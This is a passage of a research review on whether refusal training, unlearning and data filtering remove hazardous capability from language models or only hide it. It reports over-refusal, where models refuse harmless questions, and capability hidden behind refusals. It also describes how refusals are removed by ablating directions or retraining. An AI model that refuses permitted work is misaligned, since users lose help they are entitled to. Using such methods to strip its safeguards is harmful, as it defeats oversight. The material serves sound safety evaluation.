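Papers on other new methods also report smaller recoveries. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes an addition to existing unlearning methods that lowered recovery for every method it tested, including when retraining could change all the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) corrects how researchers compare such results. A method that leaves a higher score after unlearning has less to regain, so a small rise can make it look more robust than it is. Among models that had forgotten equally well to begin with, those trained with the paper's method still scored lower after retraining.

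### Models that never learned the material

The clearest contrast with a gated model is one that was never trained on the hazardous text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They used an automatic filter to remove documents that contained suspect biological terms, and its strictest version removed about 8% to 9% of the total. They also trained a comparison model on all the documents. The filtered models had much less knowledge of hazardous biology than the comparison model and did about as well on unrelated subjects.

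O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the kind of biology they had missed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the researchers' best alternatives withstood. In contrast, as little as one demonstration could unlock a password-locked coding model. The models and tasks differ too much for an exact ratio, but the gap is very hard to explain if both kinds of model already had the relevant knowledge.

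They also ran a test close to the ideal one by training the models on general Wikipedia text, which teaches nothing about biological weapons. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, but scores rose rapidly for models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking had evidently suppressed the knowledge without destroying it.

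The researchers wrote false biology documents, hoping to make the models' ignorance more durable, but training on them often raised the filtered models' scores. False statements can't teach correct facts, so the models had probably become better at exploiting patterns in the questions. Always choosing the longest answer, for example, gets 46% on the standard version of WMDP-Bio. A modest rise in score after retraining may therefore come from better guessing rather than from recovered or relearned knowledge.

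Filtering has limits as a safeguard. The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied to them, and no defence in the study withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. Even the unfiltered model only reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio, so the results may not carry over to much stronger systems. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens of retraining is not very much in absolute terms, though they expect good training data to be hard for an attacker to obtain. The filter also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology sources in gpt-oss's training data, yet with its refusals removed the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

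### Removable knowledge and the dispute over gating

Filtering takes the knowledge away from everyone. Methods that confine knowledge to removable parameters, such as the switchable modules of Roland and colleagues, try to avoid this. Thieves who stole only a reduced model, without its virology module, would have to teach it virology almost from scratch, provided little of the subject had leaked into the shared weights. Retraining would reveal such a leak, because the reduced model would learn the subject much faster than a filtered one. If the thieves also stole the module, they would have the complete model.

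The case for removing a capability is that a gated one remains a risk, because gates fail and a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues add that there are better grounds for calling a model safe if it still lacks the relevant knowledge after many kinds of tampering than if it only refuses to help. The gpt-oss study supports this, since it found that the model's refusals could be reduced almost to zero without loss of general ability.

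Those who favour gating reply that removing dual-use knowledge also hinders legitimate use. Removal also tends to affect knowledge beyond its target. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) examined the effects of unlearning on hazardous text, harmless text from the same field, and general text. In one Llama model, a widely used method called RMU made hazardous text roughly 10,000 times harder to predict by a standard measure, and harmless text from the same field about 100 times harder. It did not affect general text, so a test of general knowledge could easily miss the loss of harmless specialist knowledge. That loss would fall mainly on the biologists and security researchers whom trusted-access programmes are meant to serve.

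The choice between removing knowledge and gating it depends largely on who will hold the weights. Refusals offer little protection in an openly released model, because anyone with modest skill can train them away, so removal is worth a considerable loss of useful knowledge. A company that keeps its weights secure can rely more on gates and monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such companies let a filtered model consult a database of dual-use knowledge only when it is working for a trusted user. The gate would then control access to the documents, and a thief who took only the model would not get them.

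## Evidence from inside the model

Retraining changes a restricted model, so if its score recovers afterward, there is still some doubt about whether the capability was present before retraining. Researchers can avoid this problem by examining the model's internal activity when it refuses. If the answer is still present in that activity, the refusal has hidden it without destroying it.

The evidence comes from activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes a text. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the activations depend on the input. A model works through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, each list has 3,584 numbers. A probe is a simple classifier or formula that researchers train to predict something from such a list. The simplest kind multiplies each activation *h* by a weight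 *w* and adds up the results:

prediction = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*.

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and its prediction rises as the activations move in that direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in the chat models they studied depended largely on one such direction.

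### Answers behind a refusal

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, looked inside three small open chat models for information the models refused to give. They chose questions that the models tended to refuse and that had numerical answers, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation, and bypassed the refusals to get answers. They then gave the models a neutral sentence that only named the occupation, and trained probes to predict the earlier answers from the resulting activations. For Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the three, the correlation between predictions and answers was around 0.7 for most questions, where 1 would be perfect. The probes did worse on the smaller models, and on questions about political figures and invented names.

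They also trained probes on the base models, which had no post-training, and applied them to the chat versions. For many questions, these probes worked about as well as probes trained on the chat models. This is close to a before-and-after comparison, and it suggests that post-training often left the relevant information in place. But many of the questions have no reliable answer, so the probes recovered what the model would have replied, which may not be true.

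*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested hazardous knowledge more directly by giving Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B the WMDP questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Llama refused about 10% of its open-ended attempts and Qwen about 1%, but both almost never refused the multiple-choice form. On multiple choice, the models were about as accurate on questions they tended to refuse in open-ended form as on questions they never refused.

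Removing the refusal direction from Llama barely affected which multiple-choice option the model chose, although it made open-ended refusals less likely. The part of the model that controls refusal therefore seems to contribute little to picking the answer, as one would expect if refusal only gates the knowledge. Not all models answer multiple-choice questions as freely as Llama. The Qwen model that Lee and colleagues trained refused most of them without its token.

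### One refusal mechanism or several

It would be easier to check whether a restriction only gates a capability if every refusal relied on one component, separate from the model's knowledge. If refusals have several sources, a helpful-only variant may still have some of them, and its scores would then understate the underlying capability.

Research since 2024 suggests that several overlapping directions inside a model control refusal. *Minionese* describes two studies from 2025 that revised earlier findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful after someone has bypassed its refusal.

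*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds were about safety, and others were about incomplete questions or tasks the model couldn't perform. Each kind had its own direction, and the typical similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Strengthening any of the directions made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the refusals were worded. Removing the main safety direction ended most safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the other categories. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a core and that each adds features of its own.

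A user who reads "I can't help with that" may not know whether the model lacks the answer or is withholding it for safety. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of refusal in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had one request about something fictional or unverifiable, one about a real but sensitive target, and an answerable version of each. They tested three open models before and after training them further on both kinds of refusal.

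For each kind, they averaged the difference in activations between the refused prompts and their answerable versions. The two resulting directions had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest, so the overlap is large. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction midway between them. This adds nothing to the first result, because if *c* is the similarity, the projection is always

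√((1 + *c*) / 2).

Even two unrelated directions, with *c* = 0, would score 0.71.

Son and colleagues also found that a probe trained to recognise safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the prompts in the ignorance test correctly. A probe trained to recognise ignorance refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the prompts in the safety test correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal differed most clearly in the final layers, where safety refusals became associated with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". They infer that a model's refusal is determined before the reason for it.

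These results don't yet provide a reliable way to tell the two kinds of refusal apart, which would be very useful for testing restricted models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe for refusals of either kind beat its baseline by about 0.45, whereas a probe for distinguishing the two kinds beat its own by only about 0.11. The activations show that a model is refusing much more clearly than they show why. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended. The ignorance prompts don't cover the harder case of a model that failed to learn some real virology.

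Refusal may look simple inside these models partly because of how developers write the training examples. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a model with 1 billion parameters and found that repeated openings such as "I'm sorry" concentrate refusal in a few directions. More varied openings spread refusal over more directions and made it harder to remove. A single dominant direction may therefore be less likely in models such as OpenAI's, which learn to give safe partial answers as well as stock refusals, but nobody has tested this on them.

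### Whether a refusal depends on knowing the answer

A model could refuse because the request looks harmful, or because it has in effect worked out the answer and found it hazardous. The refusal itself would be evidence of that knowledge only in the second case.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) supports the first account for OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. The model's representation of moral content formed during pre-training, and later training rotated it by about 40 degrees but otherwise preserved it. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the base model. Removing this direction cut refusals on the test from 25% to zero and changed the model's performance on moral judgements by only two percentage points.

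An experiment on 42 matched pairs of requests found that OLMo's refusals responded mainly to a narrow signal of harm rather than to the model's wider moral understanding. Llama 3.1 8B appeared to draw on broader moral content, so the result doesn't hold for every model. It also concerns moral understanding rather than biology. But the OLMo result fits the developers' picture, in which training adds a restriction to a model and leaves most of its knowledge unchanged.

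Token Inoculation may produce the second kind of refusal, because it trains a model on hazardous answers and refusals together. Lee and colleagues converted the activations in layer 45 of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B into scores for the next token. Adding the special token lowered the score for "Sorry" by 5.5 and for "Cannot" by 4.7, and raised the score for "virus" by 2.5. The scores are logarithmic, so a fall of 4.7 makes a word about 110 times less likely relative to a word whose score stays the same, and a rise of 2.5 makes it about 12 times more likely.

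When the researchers left the marks out of continued pre-training, the token still lowered "Cannot" by 4.2 but hardly affected "virus". Evidently, fine-tuning alone taught the model not to refuse when the token was present, and the marked documents linked the token to biology. This is evidence that the token makes biological content more accessible, but not that the content is correct. The expected answer was a single letter, and "virus" could also become more likely before a wrong answer.

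Lee and colleagues also examined the boundary between the questions the model refuses and those it answers. They reduced the activations just before each answer from 5,120 numbers to two, the first of which ran roughly from ordinary virology to hazardous biology. The two kinds of question overlapped considerably, with 43% of the ordinary virology questions inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. After plain refusal training, the boundary ran through this overlap, and the model refused both kinds equally often at any given position. After Token Inoculation, the boundary lay at the edge of the hazardous set, and the model refused only about a third of even the virology questions closest to the hazardous ones.

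They conclude that the model bases its refusals on the answer it would give, which would explain why the models that kept more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively. If so, a developer who wanted precise refusals would have a reason to teach the model any hazardous answers it didn't already know.

The evidence for this interpretation is suggestive but not conclusive. The hazardous and ordinary questions come from different benchmarks, so the model may have learned to tell them apart by their style. The plot also leaves out most of the information in the activations. Ordinary refusals also don't seem to work this way. If they depended on knowing the answer, how often a model refused a question should correlate with whether it could answer it, but Epifantsev and colleagues found no significant correlation in their models. For models with ordinary refusal training, a refusal is probably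 very weak evidence of what the model knows.

In *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) tried to measure whether hazardous content stays active inside a model during a refusal. The work is preliminary. It came from a weekend hackathon in April 2026, its main test used 75 prompts, and its internal analysis covered only two small Gemma models. In a follow-up with 100 hazardous prompts, features associated with hazards remained active in 39 of the 67 refusals. This would fit the idea that refusal masks intact knowledge, but DeLeeuw selected the features statistically and did not confirm what they represent. The supposed refusal features were also active on 82 of 100 harmless biology prompts that the model answered, so they may simply detect biology. DeLeeuw calibrated the main score on the same prompts used to test it, and on a separate set the score ranked harmless and hazardous prompts in the wrong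 order.

### The limits of probes

A probe can learn the answers from its training data instead of finding them in the model. There are only about 200 countries, so a probe with 3,584 weights could perfectly fit a made-up figure for each one. Shrivastava and Holtzman guarded against this by testing their probes on cases left out of training. But suppose a model's activations for a country's name reflect how rich the country is, and the refused answers tend to be higher for rich countries. The probe could learn that relationship and predict the held-out answers well, even if the model had never formed an answer of its own. Shrivastava and Holtzman acknowledge that using simple probes makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

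The researchers had the models compare pairs of occupations. For two of the attributes in Gemma 2 9B, the resulting rankings correlated with the probe's predictions at above 0.7, so the model may use the same information as the probe when it makes comparisons. Stronger evidence would come from changing that information inside the model and checking whether its comparisons changed too.

Holding a fact is different from having a usable skill. These studies recovered numbers, letters and signs of refusal, whereas much of the concern about biology and cybersecurity involves planning, troubleshooting and carrying out long tasks. Restriction training could damage those skills while leaving every individual fact readable. A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence that the model lacks the information, because the model may store it in a form that a simple probe can't read, or may work out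 the answer only as it writes.

Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest in these studies, gpt-oss-20b, has about 20 billion. The restricted commercial models can reason at length before they answer, which may change how refusal works. Reblitz-Richardson found that gpt-oss-20b's own reasoning could lead it into or out of a refusal. In such models, the decision may develop over many steps of reasoning, and a probe applied just before the answer would miss most of them. Only developers and the evaluators they give access to can examine a closed model's activations, so internal evidence on the restrictions that matter most would have to come from them.

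## Side effects of restrictions on other abilities

Refusal training can change how a model performs on other tasks even when it leaves the model's hazardous knowledge intact. Researchers have found safety-trained models that reason worse or refuse harmless questions and, less often, ones that do better on an unrelated task. Extra refusals can lower a test score and so be mistaken for a loss of ability.

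### Reasoning after safety training

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave that name to the loss of reasoning ability that can follow safety training. They took s1.1-32B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers, and trained all of its weights on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. In their own dataset, DirectRefusal, a short, fixed thought precedes each refusal. SafeChain, an existing dataset, has long reasoning instead. The reasoning scores average three tests of maths and graduate-level science:

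| Version | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The model lost more from DirectRefusal than it had gained from its reasoning training. The SafeChain result contradicts the SafeChain paper, which reported better safety and, on some tests, better reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, lost only one point on the science test after training on SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suspect that it lost less because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain text in a style similar to its own.

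Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that idea by having a smaller model, s1.1-7B, put the safety examples into its own words before training on them. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples cut its average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%, but training on the reworded ones cut it only to 48.7%. The model gave safe answers 96.3% of the time with the reworded examples, compared with 99.5% with the originals. Rewording helped by 21 points on a second dataset but by only three on a third. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from how the examples are written rather than from learning to refuse.

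Some of the ability that seems lost may remain. A model trained on hundreds of short, fixed thoughts could learn to stop thinking early on every question, including maths problems. It would then show less reasoning ability, while its underlying ability stayed much the same. The smaller loss from SafeChain's longer reasoning fits this explanation, but accuracy scores alone can't confirm it. Xie and colleagues also limited thinking and answer together to 5,000 tokens. Even before safety training, s1.1-7B scored only 28.7% on one broad knowledge test, half the score of an ordinary model of the same size, so it may often have reached the token limit before finishing.

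Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, blame the loss on unnecessary changes to the weights. They used LoRA, a method that freezes each weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + (*α* / *r*)*BA*.

Here *α* sets the size of the update, and the rank *r* is the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-1 update is defined by only 8,192. In three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, rank 1 was enough to match the safety of full training, and reasoning stayed close to its original level. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) treats the loss of ability as a kind of forgetting and also uses LoRA.

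The remedy stopped working when Xue and Mirzasoleiman applied it to an ordinary instruction-following model. They argue that this happened because reasoning involves many more independent directions than instruction-following, so a small disturbance affects it less. They also didn't test the remedy against jailbreaks, and a restriction that changes so little might be easier to get past.

In November 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR$^2$*, defined the safety tax as

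tax = max(*J*₀ − *J*₁, 0),

where *J*₀ and *J*₁ are a model's average reasoning scores before and after safety training. Their method trains on safety and reasoning problems together. Whenever the safety update would lower the reasoning score, it removes the conflicting part of the update. The average went from 65.5% to 64.8% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 73.4% to 73.8% in one with 14 billion.

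By this definition the larger model showed no tax, even though its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell from 67.7% to 64.6%. Small gains in coding and one more right answer in a 30-question maths contest offset this drop. The method also trains the model further on maths and code, which could hide some damage from the safety training.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) instead recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that improving one must reduce the other. The *EvalSafetyGap* position fits the later results better, since the size of the loss varies widely with the training method.

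### The order of training

The order of two training stages can matter as much as their content. In September 2026, Son and colleagues reported what happened when they gave three models both safety training and what they call knowledge tuning. Despite its name, knowledge tuning teaches a model to decline questions that it can't answer reliably. Each cell gives the score on MMLU, then on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

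| Model | Original | Knowledge tuning first | Safety training first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.9%, 65.5% | 61.8%, 66.6% | 46.6%, 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0%, 62.6% | 70.5%, 70.1% | 61.5%, 60.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.2%, 47.6% | 69.6%, 51.8% | 60.3%, 45.3% |

Son and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses answers in general if it comes before the model has learned to refuse selectively. Alternatively, the last stage of training may have the largest effect. Their safety data includes training against needless refusals, whereas knowledge tuning alone lowered Llama's maths score to 42.3% and more than doubled its refusals of harmless prompts. A model that finishes with knowledge tuning might therefore end up overcautious. Either way, a list of the training data wouldn't be enough to predict the side effects, because Llama's MMLU scores differ by 15 points when it is trained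 on the same data in a different order.

### Telling a refused answer from a lost one

Son and colleagues also counted right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately on TriviaQA, a test of general facts. For Llama-3-8B, this gives a clearer picture of the decline:

| Version | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% |
| Knowledge tuning first | 57.5% | 12.0% | 30.5% |
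| Safety training first | 42.2% | 8.3% | 49.5% |

Most of the 21-point fall in right answers from the model trained on safety first looks like refusal. The model also gave fewer wrong answers, and it was right on 84% of the questions it answered, up from 76%. If it had forgotten facts and kept guessing, it would have given more wrong answers. These counts can't rule out forgetting, however, because knowledge tuning teaches a model to decline questions it can't answer, so it might also refuse when it has lost a fact.

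Researchers can also check which answer a model was leaning towards when it refused. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Alignment Veto*, using questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused to pick an answer, they worked out its implied answer from the scores it had given to the permitted options at the first token of its reply. They then measured how closely this matched the average answer of the people surveyed, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

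On the 29 most sensitive questions, withheld answers scored 0.718 and freely given answers scored 0.690. Across three stages of post-training, the model OLMo-32B's refusal rate on these questions rose from 9% to 19% and then 36%, while the accuracy of its remaining answers rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there. This is good evidence that training suppressed the answers without removing the underlying information.

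The method works for a group of questions but not for a single one, because relabelling the options can change the result. The difference in average accuracy also did not appear on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions. The method needs a short list of possible answers, so it can't show whether a model that refuses to plan an experiment could have planned it well. For such skills, light retraining on unrelated material, as in the work on password-locked models, is a better check.

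### Refusals of harmless questions

Models trained to refuse harmful requests can also refuse harmless ones, because the two often share words, as in "Where can I shoot a good photo?" Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced part of the problem to the stock apology that opens most refusals in training data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests along with ordinary instructions. When the training responses to the harmful requests contained both an apology and an explanation of the danger, the model answered only 39% of the harmless questions on a test of questions that resemble harmful ones. When they contained just the explanation, it answered 71%. On one safety test, the model complied with 2% of harmful requests in both cases. On another, it complied with 2% when trained with the apology and 6% when trained without it.

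They then added the apology only to training examples that contained one chosen keyword, about 51 of the 256, and left it out of the rest. They repeated this for five keywords and tested each model on 50 harmless questions per keyword. The table gives the share of questions that the models answered:

| Keyword in the harmless question | No apologies in training | Apologies tied to this keyword | Apologies tied to another keyword |
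|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

For all five words, the model answered least often when the apology had accompanied that word in training. Some differences are small, such as the six points on "kill", which amount to three questions. Answers to "money" questions fell sharply whichever keyword the researchers paired with the apology, so only a quarter of that 24-point drop is specific to the word. The pattern still suggests that a model can learn to refuse in response to a particular word, as well as to the request itself.

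The apology's meaning explains only part of this. Opening every explanation with "Thank you for asking!" also made the model refuse far more harmless questions, so a repeated opening seems to cause some of the harm regardless of its meaning. That fits Labunets's finding that repeated openings concentrate refusal in a few internal directions. A biology restriction could have the same side effect if its training examples always refuse in the same words when a virus comes up. A similar effect may explain why plain refusal training cut Qwen2.5-14B's MMLU average to 47.9%.

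General tests can miss these side effects completely. Kim and Kim's Llama models with and without apologies averaged within a point of each other on six standard benchmarks. In a more extreme case, the unlearning method in *Beyond Forgetting*, aimed at an internal direction for refusal, made Llama-3-8B refuse every harmless instruction in the test, up from 4%, while its MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%. MMLU is multiple choice, and Epifantsev and colleagues found that models almost never refuse questions in that format.

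Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts before safety training and 47.7% after it. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%. The version that refused 47.7% appears to be the same one whose reasoning scores barely changed, since the safety scores reported for each are identical. Its safety tax, as they define it, was almost zero, but its users would have noticed a large difference.

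Developers can also change how often a released model refuses. SecureBio now runs its 542 BioTIER prompts regularly on models from ten developers. Most results changed little between October 6 and November 5, 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless biology prompts to about 57% in early November. A low score on the launch version therefore may not reflect a lasting loss of ability.

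### Gains on unrelated tasks

The clearest gains come from *Beyond Forgetting*, a study that first appeared in January 2026. It examines representation misdirection, an unlearning method that changes a model's activations on hazardous text. If *h*₀ is the original activation, training pushes the new one towards

*h*₀ + *cv*,

where *v* is a chosen direction and *c* sets the distance. Training also keeps the activations for ordinary text close to where they were. Earlier versions of the method mostly used a random direction. Here the researchers picked directions that stood for something, such as the difference between a prompt with an instruction and the same prompt without one. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

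| Task | Original, no instruction | After unlearning, no instruction | Original, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the opposite of a word | 1.2% | 30.5% | 59.7% |
| Put a verb in the past tense | 0.0% | 28.4% | 72.1% |
| Name a country's capital | 11.9% | 70.4% | 91.5% |
| Name a person's language | 0.0% | 7.8% | 80.3% |

Accuracy on WMDP's hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 55.7% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Training on hazardous text had evidently improved performance on unrelated tasks.

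But the original model did better on all four tasks when it was given an instruction. Without one, its prompt contained little more than a word and a blank label, and the unlearning seems to have built the missing instruction into the weights. Expressed capability rose on these tasks, but underlying capability, meaning what the model can do with good prompting, did not. The pattern was similar for maths in Qwen2.5-7B, whose GSM8K score rose from 10.1% to 47.2%, still far below the 81.8% that the original model reached with five worked examples. In this case, the hazardous score fell only to 41.6%, and MMLU dropped by 13 points.

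The gain in truthfulness is harder to explain away. Mistral's score rose from 28.2% to 34.1% on a multiple-choice test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, although the researchers had built the truthfulness direction from half of the same benchmark's open-ended questions. Scores fell in biology and cybersecurity, the only sensitive subjects tested. The method may have masked that knowledge without erasing it, as the researchers accept and as recovery after retraining would suggest.

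Ordinary safety training can raise a score too. In Son and colleagues' experiments, safety training alone on the same data raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on school maths from 62.6% to 71.1% but lowered Llama-3-8B's from 65.5% to 50.3%. Because the effect varied between models, a different developer can't predict much from either result.

### Strong refusals without a measured loss

Tests of Grok 4.6, a 2026 model from xAI, suggest that a model can firmly refuse dangerous biology tasks without getting worse at other biology work. LatchBio, a biology software company, gave it disguised dangerous tasks and routine research tasks. It was the only model tested that refused more than half of the dangerous tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones, regardless of which software LatchBio ran it in. On LatchBio's other biology benchmarks, it made no mistaken refusals and performed about as well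 as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all of its refusals came from the model itself rather than from outside filters, so the results are relevant to how training affects a model's weights.

In an earlier test, LatchBio's *Grok 4.6 is a Frontier Biology Model* also placed the launch version near Opus 5, though that version did worse than its predecessor on one benchmark. Refusals improved considerably in the later version, with no obvious fall in its overall standing. This is encouraging, but xAI may have changed other things between the tests. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 improved on its predecessors in both refusals and biological ability, and general progress could easily hide a small loss of ability from refusal training. Comparing Grok with other companies' models can't show how well it would have done without that training.

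SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are stronger evidence because SecureBio is a nonprofit and compared versions of one checkpoint. It found that the model remained highly capable across its benchmarks, that its results compared with earlier models were mixed, and that OpenAI's updated variant refused every screening-evasion request. The tests covered only biology, so they would not detect damage to mathematical ability, where Huang and colleagues measured their largest losses.

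## How to test that a restriction has not changed capability

To show that a restriction has not changed a model's capability, a developer has to compare the restricted model with the model it started from and with a control that had the same training without the restriction. Lee and colleagues made only the first comparison for Token Inoculation, while Liu and colleagues made both in their medical experiment with SudoLM. The developer should plan the test before training the restriction, because outsiders can't reconstruct the starting model or the control afterwards.

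### The protocol

1. Save the weights just before the restriction training begins. Write down the tests, the elicitation effort and the size of change that would matter, so that nobody can choose them later to suit the results.
2. Train a control from the saved checkpoint. Give it the same documents, the same answers and the same number of training steps as the restricted model, but nothing that makes its answers conditional. For a token-based gate, this means leaving out the token and the refusals. For plain refusal training, harmless replies of similar length can take the refusals' place.
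3. Test all three models with the gate open and with it shut. The open-gate scores measure capability, while the shut-gate scores show whether the restriction works and what it costs ordinary users. The starting model and the control have no gate, but they should still get the same inputs, including any token, in case the token itself affects their answers.
4. Use the same prompts, tools, token limits and number of attempts for every model.
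5. Count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.
6. Test the sensitive domain, the harmless domains next to it and some unrelated ones. For a virology restriction, these might be hazardous virology, ordinary biology and law.

Lee and colleagues trained two partial controls. They trained one on the refusals and general data but no hazardous answers, and the other on all the data with the marks removed from the documents. These were good controls for finding out what makes refusals selective, but both models still learned to refuse, so neither shows how training on the same biology data would have affected a model without a gate.

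Evaluators can easily lift a restriction that depends on a token or a classifier, but they cannot simply switch off a learned refusal. After Lee and colleagues trained two models further against jailbreaks, the gated model scored 43.6% on open-ended hazardous questions when given the token, while the model with plain refusal training scored 0.5%. The lower score is almost no evidence of what that model could do if it did not refuse. In such a case, evaluators could briefly retrain all three models on the same unrelated material, as researchers do to unlock password-locked models. If all three learn about the same amount from the retraining, its effect largely cancels out in the comparison.

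Small differences in test set-up can affect scores as much as the restriction does. The original Llama 3.1-8B scored 71.8% on WMDP-Bio with a plain-text prompt and 69.8% with a chat layout, with no training in between. OpenAI slightly changed how it scored the ExploitBench hacking test between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and scores rose a little as a result. Rerunning an old checkpoint is therefore safer than copying its score from an old report.

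Unequal effort in testing the two models is harder to spot. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, since better prompts, further fine-tuning or longer runs might bring out more capability. But the difference between two lower bounds doesn't bound the actual difference in capability. If evaluators spent a week improving the prompts for the restricted model and an afternoon on the control, the restricted model could score higher for that reason alone.

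A refusal can also be mistaken for lost knowledge. In the multiple-choice tests, Lee and colleagues' software looked for 16 stock phrases, such as "cannot provide", and otherwise tried to find a letter from A to D. If a model declined in other words, the software would record a wrong answer. With the gate open, refusals should be close to zero, or at least no more common than in the starting model. Llama refused 2.3% of the hazardous questions with the token supplied, compared with 2.0% before training.

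### The change attributable to the restriction

Let C(start), C(control) and C(restricted) be the three models' scores on one test with the gate open. The change attributable to the restriction is

[C(restricted) − C(start)] − [C(control) − C(start)].

The first bracket contains everything that happened to the restricted model. The second contains what the same training did without the restriction. The starting score appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels out and leaves

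C(restricted) − C(control).

Any error in measuring the starting model also cancels, but only if both models come from the same checkpoint and are evaluated on the same test.

The SudoLM experiment shows how much a control can matter. Llama2-7B's medical score rose by 8.7 points with the gate and by 6.8 points in the control, which used the medical data alone, so only 1.9 points are attributable to the gate. Lee and colleagues can't make the same calculation for Token Inoculation because they had no control.

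The starting score still matters, because anyone who steals the restricted model gets the results of all its training and not just of the gate. These invented scores show how the two kinds of change can come apart:

| Start | Control | Restricted | Total change | Attributable to the restriction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | Nothing changed that the test can detect |
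| 70% | 80% | 80% | +10 | 0 | The training material raised the score and the gate did nothing |
| 70% | 80% | 74% | +4 | −6 | The material raised the score and the gate took back part of the gain |
| 70% | 70% | 76% | +6 | +6 | The gate itself raised the score |

In the second row, the developer could truthfully claim that the gate changed nothing, but it would be wrong to add that the restricted model knows nothing new. Evaluators should also do the calculation separately for each domain. A change that is about the same in every domain probably comes from answer format or general training, while a change only in the sensitive domain is more likely to involve knowledge.

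### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A conventional significance test starts from the assumption that two models are equally good, and rejects it only if the results would be surprising if it were true. Unsurprising results don't show that the models are equally good. With 20 questions, the test would almost always miss a five-point change, so a developer could get "no significant difference" by running a small test.

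To support a claim of no change, evaluators choose an equivalence margin, δ, before they see the results. This is the largest change they would accept as unimportant. They then calculate a confidence interval, the range of true changes reasonably compatible with the data. They can call the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin, the test is inconclusive. For the narrower claim that a restriction adds no knowledge, only the upper end has to stay within the margin. Statisticians often use a 90% interval for these tests, and a 95% interval is slightly stricter.

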